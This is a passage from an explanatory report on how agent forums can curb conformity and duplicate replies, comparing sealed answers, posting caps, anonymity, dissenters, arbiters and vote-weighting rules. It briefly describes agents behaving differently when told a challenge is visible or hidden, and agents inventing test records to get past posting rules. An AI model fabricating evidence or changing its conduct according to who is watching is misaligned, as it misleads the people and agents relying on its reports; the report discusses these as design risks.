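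4. Discussion opens. Agents can post new verdicts, which appear beside their sealed ones.

Step 2 calls for evidence because agents that exchange only verdicts may never mention the facts behind them. In the hidden-profile tasks, groups did far better when every agent had to disclose its facts at the start.

Researchers have tried several forms of this on agents, including the separate assessments in *POIROT*. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) tested two designs in which every agent first drafts its own solution. In one, the agents then hold a normal discussion. In the other, they never discuss their drafts, and in each later round they see only the solutions from the round before.

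*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a variant that samples a large pool of separate answers and starts the debate from the most varied subset. This makes it more likely that the debate starts with at least one right answer, but the subset no longer shows how common each answer was. If nine of ten answers are that the library corrupts dates and one is that it doesn't, a varied pair contains one of each. A forum that uses this method should keep the whole pool so it can count the answers.

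Sealing slows the forum down. If agents wake every 30 minutes, it takes half an hour for all of them to have a chance to answer. Sealing also duplicates work, since twelve agents that each run a ten-minute test use two hours of machine time. For most claims, sealed answers from three or four agents on unrelated systems would probably be enough.

Telling agents that their answers are private could affect whether they respond at all. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) gave models forum posts with a challenge marked as either visible to other commenters or hidden. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's coding tool, declined to respond to 51.3% of the visible challenges and 20.0% of the hidden ones. The open model gpt-oss-20B did the reverse, declining 23.6% of the visible challenges and 65.9% of the hidden ones. The safest way to prompt for a sealed answer is therefore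 to leave out any mention of who will read it.

### Ten copies of one model, debating or alone

Once the forum has published the sealed answers, its operators have to decide whether discussion is worthwhile. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of one small model. All ten agents answered separately, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasons before revising. In the isolated condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult exam questions (MMLU-Hard).

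| Questions | Model | Team accuracy, debate | Team accuracy, isolated | Tokens, debate | Tokens, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
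| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Isolation did better than debate in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama could easily be due to chance. Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly because every agent had to read what nine others wrote.

The Qwen results on GSM-Hard show why discussion can make a vote less accurate even when it makes individual agents more accurate. Individual agents were right 56.1% of the time after debating and 54.0% after working alone. But voting added 7 points to the isolated agents' accuracy and less than 3 to the debaters', because the debaters' errors had become more alike. The effect was milder for Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents, where debate improved individual answers but not the majority vote.

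In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems before revising. Qwen did better on GSM-Hard with this irrelevant material (63.2%) than with its peers' work on the actual problem, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the harm. Limiting how many peers each agent reads didn't help much. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most common peer answer almost as often when they saw two peers (69.4%) as when they saw nine (73.4%), and debate still never beat isolation.

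The biggest gap in the table, Ministral's on GSM-Hard, is the least reliable. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited GSM-Hard answers to 350 tokens, and judging from the reported counts, debating Ministral agents wrote about 338 on average in the last round, so many answers were probably cut off. They found this problem on MMLU-Hard and raised the limit there, but not for the arithmetic. All the results except Qwen's on GSM-Hard also come from only 100 questions, each run three times.

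These models are small, and the agents had only their own reasoning to exchange. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents that shared the same context kept their initial option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons over a complete debate. If agents rarely change their answers, neither sealing those answers nor discussing them has much effect. Neither experiment covers the case where an agent brings evidence the others couldn't have worked out alone, such as a test log from another system.

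### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, keeps panellists separate over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as the panellists, and each estimates a quantity separately. A mediator, also a language model, then summarises the statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement, without naming anyone. The panellists revise their estimates, and the software combines them after the last round.

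A forum could run this by asking agents for the probability that the thread's claim is true. The summary lets agents exchange arguments without seeing each other's individual verdicts, but including an average would give them another form of vote count. In the film-rating experiment by Zhong and colleagues, a visible average fixed the outcome almost at once. A more cautious summary would list arguments and test results without the average. The forum should also keep the first-round answers, because only those are independent.

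Classic Delphi panels stop when the experts agree. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) runs a fixed number of rounds instead. A fixed number suits an agent forum better, because stopping at agreement counts premature consensus as success.

Anonymity and extra rounds don't remove errors that the panellists share. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used a panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst, all running on GPT-4o mini. If their errors correlated at 0.37, about the level Hossain and colleagues found between two judges trained from one model, the 50 would provide as much evidence as 2.6 independent experts. Assigning different roles may lower the correlation somewhat, but it doesn't give the model any new facts.

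### Hidden votes and shuffled replies

A forum can collect votes without showing them, but it also has to stop ranking by them, since agents can infer the votes from the order of the feed. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, which tested agents directly, every model moved away from the choices it made independently when counts were visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 randomised experiment on people in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

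Hiding comment scores on Moltbook would have almost no effect, good or bad, because 97.3% of comments there had no upvotes. Hiding post scores is more useful, because those scores affect which threads agents open. Hiding social signals can also have unexpected side effects. In the simulated social network of *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), hiding social statistics such as follower counts made agents follow and repost slightly more, apparently because they had been using the counts to filter out low-status accounts.

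Shuffling the replies for each reader spreads the advantage of being listed first across all the replies. Bertalanič and Fortuna always listed the most confident peer first and found that agents tended to side with that peer. Their experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of stated confidence, so it only weakly supports shuffling. In the song experiment, a random order reduced herding for all but one model, though some herding remained while the counts were visible.

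A forum can shuffle the direct replies to the opening post and keep the branch below each one in order. Shuffling every post would make conversations unreadable, because an answer could appear above its question. The forum should also record the order each agent saw, so that the operator can measure how much position matters.

### Hidden names

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates in which each of five agents read one other agent's answer. Normally the prompt labelled one answer as the agent's own and the other as the peer's. The anonymised version removed those labels.

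When a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters disagreed with its peer on medical questions, it switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels identifying who gave each answer, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Choosing at random would also produce an even split, so the effect on right and wrong answers is better evidence that anonymity helped. It made agents with the right answer 64.3% less likely to adopt a peer's wrong one, but agents with the wrong answer only 14.9% less likely to adopt a peer's right one.

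This was one of the stronger results. Peer labels increased conformity in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, the model favoured its own answer, so hiding the labels made it relatively more willing to follow its peer.

Hiding usernames on a forum is a different change, because an agent opening a thread for the first time has no earlier answer of its own there to confuse with a peer's. Hu and Qu found that attributing a repeated wrong answer to experts increased its effect, but attributing it to ordinary people did not. This suggests that a forum would do best to hide karma, badges and job titles, and shouldn't expect much from hiding plain names.

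Anonymity also makes it harder to notice that several replies come from one owner. The forum can give each account a temporary name for each thread and keep its real name on file, so that readers can follow a conversation and the operator can still merge accounts that share an owner. The forum should leave the description of each test visible, including the machine image.

### Limits per agent and per thread

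Limits on posting are the only remedy here with evidence from a large public agent forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered Moltbook's rules from archived copies of its instruction files, covering 30 January to 5 March 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Rule |
|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between comments |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community |
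| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion or financial spam in the general community |
| 25 February | A mathematical puzzle to solve before a new post becomes public |

The comment limit had no visible site-wide effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents hid the effect, but weak enforcement is at least as likely. One account made 58,995 posts and comments during the 40 days they studied, while the limit would have allowed it about 4,000 comments. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes another account, eudaemon_0, that joined on 29 January and wrote 6,224 comments over eleven days. To stay within the limit, it would have had to write more than 5,000 of them in its first two or three days.

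The cap for new agents looks far more effective, though it may not have caused the whole drop in activity. Average activity on an agent's first day fell by 88%, from 32.9 posts and comments to 4.0. Nearly all of the fall was in comments, which went from about 29 per new agent to 0.4, far below the cap of 20. A cap could lower the average that much only if a few accounts had been writing most of the comments. Another possible explanation is the mbc-20 token scheme, which filled the site with automatic posts the day after the cap began. Agents that join to post token commands don't need to comment. Average first-day posts stayed at 3.6, slightly above the supposed maximum of 3.

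Even a well-enforced per-agent limit does little to prevent crowding. If two hundred agents each write one comment in the same thread, none comes near a limit of 100. Limits borrowed from human networks are even less suitable, because their designers set them so that ordinary people never notice them. Bluesky's *Rate Limits*, for example, explains that the network set one threshold with its most active human users in mind.

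Capping the number of comments per thread would limit crowding directly and affect very few threads. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 0.49% of Moltbook's posts had 100 comments or more, but these held about 62% of all comments. If every thread had closed at 100 comments, about half of the site's 19.6 million comments would have been lost, unless agents had posted them elsewhere. This estimate is a calculation rather than a test result, and it doesn't measure the value of those comments.

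### Duplicate checks, claims and timing

With a duplicate check, the forum fetches the thread again just before an agent posts and compares the draft with the existing replies. If a reply is similar, the forum shows it to the agent, which must say what its draft adds. The forum has to process drafts one at a time, because otherwise five agents that finish similar drafts at the same time would all pass.

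The closest test on agents is *Hear Both Sides* (2026). It filters what debating agents read, not what they post, and passes on only messages that differ. In one of its examples, two of three agents wrongly answer 117 and the third correctly answers 124. Showing each answer once keeps 124 in view and removes the appearance of a majority for 117. The same filter would do harm if the two matching answers came from separate tests, because it would hide the second result, which is evidence. A forum should therefore compare the system, version and command behind each result rather than the wording.

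Four other rules are proposals, partly borrowed from the way people share work:

| Rule | How a forum would apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | After ten replies in ten minutes, the thread accepts no more for half an hour | Urgent corrections have to wait too |
| Staggered wake-ups | Each agent gets its own random minute within the visiting interval | Later agents read earlier verdicts |
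| Claims on tasks | An agent reserves a named test for 20 minutes before running it | An agent that crashes blocks the test until the reservation expires |
| Notice of enough replies | The thread lists the tests it still needs and asks agents to post nothing else | Agents may ignore it |

A cooling-off period gives agents time to test a claim before others repeat it. If a test takes ten minutes and a reply that just echoes an earlier post takes 30 seconds, the echoes will arrive first, but after a half-hour pause the tests will be finished too. The forum should reopen the thread to waiting agents in random order, or they will all post at once.

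Staggering agents' wake times reduces duplicate replies but makes the replies less independent. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), Moltbook agents woke every 20 minutes with one shared checklist. If thirty such agents wake in the same minute, they can't copy one another's replies, but they may write the same thing independently. If their wake times are spread evenly over the interval, they arrive 40 seconds apart, and most can see nearly everything posted before them. This helps them avoid repetition but also creates the conditions for a cascade. An operator can get both benefits by waking agents together to give sealed answers, then staggering them for the discussion.

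Letting agents claim tasks also conflicts with sealing their answers, because claims prevent the repeated tests that sealed answers encourage. The two can work together if a claim names the test and the system but not the result. Other agents can then choose a different system without learning what anyone found. For an important assertion, the forum could let two or three agents claim the same test, each on a separately built machine.

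A notice is only text, and agents may ignore it. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from Moltbook that hard limits work and soft guidance doesn't, but their data don't fully support this. The comment limit had no visible effect, while new advice in the March checklist may have helped to cut posting. Where the advice appears may matter more. After Moltbook added its long-standing advice to upvote good posts to the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose, but only from 4.4% to 4.8%. A notice should probably appear when the agent is deciding whether to post, and it should leave out the tally of verdicts, because showing it would restore the influence that hiding counts removes.

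### The library thread under a cap and under sealed answers

In the thread about the software library, only the third, seventh and twelfth replies report tests. The two tests on the shared image again count as one source. Different rules about what agents see and when they may post would have produced different records of the thread.

| Rule | Replies published | For | Against | Not tested | Sources |
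|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cap of six | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap of six, with new tests exempt | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sealed answers, if the nine run no test | 12 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Sealed answers, if the nine test on the shared image | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A plain cap of six replies makes the thread worse because it keeps five echoes and one test but excludes the only contrary evidence, leaving a unanimous record. If the decisive reply were equally likely to appear in any of the twelve positions, this cap would exclude it half the time.

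Exempting replies that report a new test solves most of the problem. The forum rejects the last four echoes and publishes both of the later tests. But an agent with nothing to add can now post only by claiming to have run a test, so the exemption encourages agents to make tests up. An operator with command logs can catch invented tests, and a public forum can at least require output that other agents can try to reproduce. The exemption should also cover questions about existing tests. "Did you both use the same image?" doesn't report a test, but the answer could show that two tests were effectively the same test.

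Sealed answers help most if the nine agents run no test. Their "not tested" replies show that an apparent majority of eleven to one is two tests against one, and the system listed with each answer shows that those two tests came from the same image. This works only if the form allows "not tested" as an answer. If it requires a verdict, the nine agents will guess, possibly all the same way, since they may all run on one model.

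If all nine instead test the library on copies of the shared image, sealing their replies doesn't help. A broken time-zone setting in that image would make all eleven agents wrongly report corrupted dates, even if none had read the others' replies. This is the "monoculture collapse" that Reid and colleagues describe. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools, but leaves a direct test of that to future work. In the library thread, three sealed tests on separately built systems would take 30 minutes of machine time, compared with almost two hours for eleven tests on the shared image, which would still all depend on the same time-zone setting.

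## Dissenters, checkers and the counting of votes

Forum rules can stop agents from copying one another, but an agent that reads a discussion still has to decide what to do when the others disagree with it. Telling agents to stand firm can counter conformity, but an agent that resists persuasion is also harder to correct when it is wrong.

### Resistance and receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo measured both sides of this problem in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. Each of their 23 open models first answered questions alone, then answered again after reading that several peers had all given a different answer. Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when the peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when the peers are right.

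With no remedy, resistance was 75% and receptivity 60% on MMLU's broad-knowledge questions. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, resistance fell to 18% and receptivity rose to 94%. The models followed their peers most, right or wrong, when they were least able to check an answer.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies. Five asked the model for an immediate answer, while the sixth let it reason first. Across the first five, more resistance came with less receptivity, in a nearly linear relationship. The table gives the average changes on MMLU for three of these five and for the sixth.

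| Remedy | Resistance (points) | Receptivity (points) | How often the agent must be right for the remedy to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more peer, with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% |
| A prompt to reflect before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| A prompt to change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | any |

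The last column is calculated from the other two. Suppose an agent disagrees with a unanimous group and one side is right. The prompt to reflect saves 7.9 more right answers per hundred cases where the agent is right, but loses 15.3 corrections per hundred cases where it is wrong. It therefore raises accuracy only if the agent is right in more than 15.3/(15.3 + 7.9), or 66%, of such disagreements.

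Hussain and Nielbo wrote the third prompt specifically to avoid this trade-off, but it didn't work. The exchange alone doesn't show whether the group is right, so an instruction can only make the model favour its own answer or the group's. To do better, the model needs information from outside the group.

Reasoning can supply that information when the model can work out the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it had no clear effect on either, and the small overall gains in the table could be due to chance. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across their question sets, but a rater who knew nothing of the study assigned 56 of the 57 subjects in the same way. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up or running a tool would help more widely,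 though they did not test this. If they are right, an agent that can test the software library would benefit more from a machine to run the test on than from advice about independence.

Hao and colleagues tried a more selective remedy. They trained a statistical model to predict, from the first round of answers, which agents would adopt a peer's answer. They added a prompt encouraging independence in the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk. In those cases, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0). The fall in wrong-to-right switches is also uncertain, since its interval just reaches zero. The clearest effect was on switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

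The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the true answers to select agents that had started out right, had kept their answer when reconsidering alone and were at high risk of switching. An operator who already knew which agents were right would not need the prompt. Without that knowledge, it is difficult to choose which agents to prompt, because Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would change their answers, but only poorly whether the change would be a mistake.

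### Reputation, courts and peer review

Anthropic describes the same difficulty with two experiments. In the first, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The second experiment was the hidden-profile task, where groups fail when they give too little weight to a fact that only one member has.

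More suspicion would help in the first experiment and hurt in the second. Anthropic argues that people handle this tradeoff with institutions that make trust conditional. People who deceive others risk their reputations. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and peer reviewers challenge an author's claims. Agents mostly lack these institutions, which change people's incentives to speak honestly without making anyone a better judge of truth.

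This is an argument by analogy, and neither experiment gave agents such an institution. The trade-off also seems less strict across models than across prompts, because newer models generally detected lies better and more capable ones did better on the hidden profile.

A forum that wanted to use reputation would have to base it on outcomes. Moltbook's karma measures how many votes an agent attracts, which is a poor guide to accuracy. The forum could instead record how often later checks upheld an agent's "confirmed" replies, with separate records for different kinds of claim. It would have to attach the record to the owner as well as the account, or an owner could discard a bad record by registering a new agent. Even good records are of limited use when many agents share a build, because ten agents that have each been right for months could all be wrong about the first bug that involves their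 common machine image.

### Appointed dissenters and real ones

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In an experiment on people, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three versions of a devil's advocate with a member who truly disagreed. The real dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three. Allen and Levine found in 1969, according to Hussain and Nielbo, that people conformed less on every kind of question when a partner gave the answer they themselves favoured. A partner who broke the unanimity with a more extreme answer reduced conformity only on some kinds of question.

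Hussain and Nielbo saw much the same in language models. Adding one peer with the right answer to a wrong majority reduced how often models gave up a right answer:

| Questions | All peers wrong | Wrong majority, one right dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| SimpleQA | 71.0% | 54.9% |

The devil's advocate in their tests gave a second wrong answer. It changed resistance by 1.5 points or less on every set, and on MMLU it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models. Models resisted more when someone else gave the right answer, but breaking the unanimity alone had little effect.

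The test is harder on the role than many forums would be. If a claim is either true or false, an advocate who opposes a wrong consensus automatically takes the right side. But the advocate would oppose a right consensus too, so its objection is no evidence of whether the consensus is right. The objection can also do harm, since a single wrong peer, with no majority behind it, made Hussain and Nielbo's models abandon 11.2% of their right answers on MMLU.

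An advocate is more useful if its job is to find evidence. In the thread about the software library, the operator could assign one agent to run the old version on the shared image, which nobody has done. If that version produced the right dates, the agent would report that, and the consensus would be better supported. An agent that only replies "we should be careful about this claim" adds no information and takes some of every later reader's attention.

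Another approach is to make sure that a real minority is heard. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped agents by their first answers and let only the most confident agent from each group join the discussion, so an answer with one supporter got as many speakers as an answer with nine. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this took half as long as ordinary debate and was about as accurate.

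The researchers also found that confident disagreement predicted which messages would correct a reader's wrong answer. This is partly true by construction, because a message that repeats the wrong answer can hardly correct it. The method is also flawed for a forum because it treats agents with the same answer as interchangeable. It would let only one of two agents speak even if they had reached that answer through separate tests.

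### Different starting points and different models

An operator can't order agents to disagree sincerely, but can choose agents that are likely to. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than just a spread of estimates. For example, ten agents can give ten different estimates that are all too high.

The simplest way to make agents differ is to vary their prompts. Anthropic gave each of its nine automated alignment researchers a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weights of the training data. The agents trained a strong model under a weak model's supervision and were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could reach. They closed 97% of it, compared with 23% for two human researchers.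 When all the agents started from the same prompt, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. Prescribing every step of the work also hurt the agents' performance.

That experiment is good evidence that varied prompts broaden a search, but weaker evidence about judging claims, because a server scored every idea and the agents didn't have to rely on one another's opinions. Nine agents prompted to examine the library in different ways could still all misread an error message in the same way.

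Making a model's output more random has even less effect. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (*Consensus is Not Verification*, 2026) raised the temperature, which controls that randomness, from 0.7 to 1.0. The most common of 25 answers changed in only 2.9% of cases.

Using different models can help a great deal, but not on every kind of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one strong model write twelve candidate answers to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. Consensus among several other models beat both the most common candidate and the choice of a single judging model. On the benchmark with the biggest gain, the consensus picked a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common candidate. On the easiest benchmark, the gain was half a percentage point. The paper attributes the gains to different models making different errors.

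Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled answers from five open models, 125 for each question, on general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts. They found no way of combining the answers that was consistently more accurate than taking a single one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among fifteen models did worse than the best single model.

The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. On a hard mathematics problem, wrong calculations can produce many different answers, while correct ones all produce the same answer. In the contest problems that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. But a popular misconception about a fact or a law leads most models to the same mistake.

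Their main experiment also used only yes/no questions, which they consider the most favourable case for voting. In one respect it is the least favourable, because all wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same. Many claims on a working forum have this form, including whether the library corrupts dates. For these claims, it helps most to vary whatever is most likely to make the checkers err together. If the operator suspects the machine image, repeating the check on a second image will help more than repeating it with a second model.

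### A record behind every "confirmed"

A forum could require each agent that writes "confirmed" to attach a record of its test, with at least these details:

- the exact claim it tested and the version of the software;
- the command it ran and the full output;
- the system it used, including the machine image;
- the result that would have counted against the claim.

If the third and seventh replies in the library thread had come with such records, any reader would have seen that both tests used the same image. The nine echoes would have had no records to attach. The last item in the record guards against tests that could not have failed, such as one that checks whether the library loads.

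No experiment seems to have tested such a requirement on an agent forum, but related results show why the records would have to be checked. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues showed agents a peer's wrong answer, with or without an explanation. They chose cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so agents were misled more often than they would be in ordinary discussion.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
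|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Plausible detail made all three models more likely to accept a false answer. An invented test record would probably have a similar effect, so requiring records without checking them could make a forum easier to mislead. Confident wording seems to matter less. Hussain and Nielbo's models followed wrong peers slightly less often when the peers claimed to be certain.

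The operator doesn't have to rerun every test. If it reruns one record in five, chosen at random, an agent that invents ten records has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of having at least one checked. Each rerun should use a separately built system.

### Arbiters and the 45-agent forum

An arbiter is an agent that takes no part in a discussion and decides what to accept from it. Anthropic used one on a forum where 45 agents, all with the same prompt, searched for security flaws. After the agents had reviewed one another's findings, the arbiter made the final decision on whether each submitted flaw was real and hadn't been reported before.

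For comparison, Anthropic assigned separate agents running the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, to different sections of the code. The forum found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 21. For two reasons, these counts don't show that the forum was thirteen times better.

First, the forum used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the forum found 9.9 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 3.2, which reduces the difference to about three to one. Second, the separate agents had instructions to look in each project's core directories, while the forum's agents could search anywhere. About half of the forum's finds were outside those directories. Within them, the forum found about 4.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis.

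The forum found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found, so an operator who wants to find as many flaws as possible has good reason to use both methods. The forum also let its agents choose where to search, and they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

The experiment doesn't show how much the peer review or the arbiter contributed, because Anthropic reports no run without them and doesn't say how many false findings either one rejected. The agents didn't depend on one another's results, so a mistake by one was unlikely to mislead the rest. Claims about security flaws are also unusually easy to check, because an agent can often trigger the flaw.

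An arbiter that only reads may be little better than the agents it judges. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a single model choosing between candidate answers was right less often on one benchmark than a simple count of the candidates (30.0% against 36.7%). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes that the arbiter examine the agents' reasoning instead of their final answers, because counting answers doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid. On a working forum, the arbiter can also run the decisive test itself. It should do this before seeing the tally of stances, and preferably on a different model and machine image from the agents in the thread.

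### Counting sources and weighing them

If no arbiter can settle a claim, the forum has to combine the evidence it has. The simplest improvement on counting replies is to give each distinct source one vote. In the library thread, this changes the count from 11–1 to 1–1.

Sources need not have equal weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for voters whose errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. For a choice between two answers, a voter that is right with probability x should get the weight

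ln(x / (1 − x))

A voter that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one that guesses gets 0. If a group has one 90% voter and two 60% voters, a simple majority is right 79% of the time. With these weights, the better voter outweighs the other two together, so the group is right 90% of the time.

A forum seldom knows how accurate its agents are. Ai and colleagues estimate this from how often the agents agree over many questions, without needing the right answers. With four models, including GPT-4o, weighting votes using these estimates raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% when judging which of two responses was better, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU. On MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%, so the group was still wrong about three times in four.

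Estimating agents' accuracy from how often they agree would be risky in an open thread. Agents that copy one another agree often, so the method would overrate their accuracy and give them more weight. The forum would first have to remove copied answers and merge those that share a source, or use only sealed answers.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can select a minority's answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

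Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Eighty wrongly say yes and predict that 95% of people will agree. Twenty know the right answer, but they also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% say yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks it. The rule works because the people who know the answer also know that most others will get it wrong.

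In tests on people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, according to MIT News. The tests covered state capitals, general knowledge, diagnoses by dermatologists and art prices. Language models have not shown the same benefit.

- Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 code-review items. The rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. It did give better calibrated results, meaning that the level of confidence matched the actual accuracy more closely.
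- Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain over a single answer with five open models.
- Ai and colleagues simulated four independent agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. With two possible answers, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. Their version inferred each agent's prediction from past agreement instead of asking for it.

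The likely reason is that language models rarely form the informed minority that the rule needs. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict what other models will say much better than they judge what is true. On 35 expert questions, picking the *less* surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. That doesn't make the reversed rule useful, because it did no better than chance on the other question sets. (An appendix claims large gains for the ordinary rule on the expert questions, but the results for individual models show nothing of the kind.)

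The rule is especially fragile in a nearly unanimous thread. Eleven of the twelve agents in the library thread, or 92%, support the claim. The rule would accept the claim if their average prediction had been 90% but reject it if the average had been 95%. An agent that has read the tally would probably repeat it as its prediction, which would leave nothing to compare. Any forum that tries the rule should therefore collect the predictions with the sealed answers.

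Different counting rules can give different verdicts on the same thread. For the weighted count below, suppose that in past checks, tests on the shared image were right 70% of the time and tests on the twelfth agent's system were right 90% of the time.

| Counting rule | For | Against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per reply | 11 | 1 | for |
| One vote per reported test | 2 | 1 | for |
| One vote per source | 1 | 1 | tied |
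| Sources weighted by past accuracy | 0.85 | 2.20 | against |

For a reader who started at even odds, the weighted count gives odds of about 4 to 1 against the claim. That result depends on how well the two accuracy figures apply to this bug, and each figure may be based on only a few past checks. If the forum doesn't trust those figures, the tie describes the evidence more fairly. Either way, the forum has a better reason to run the old version on the shared image than to close the thread.
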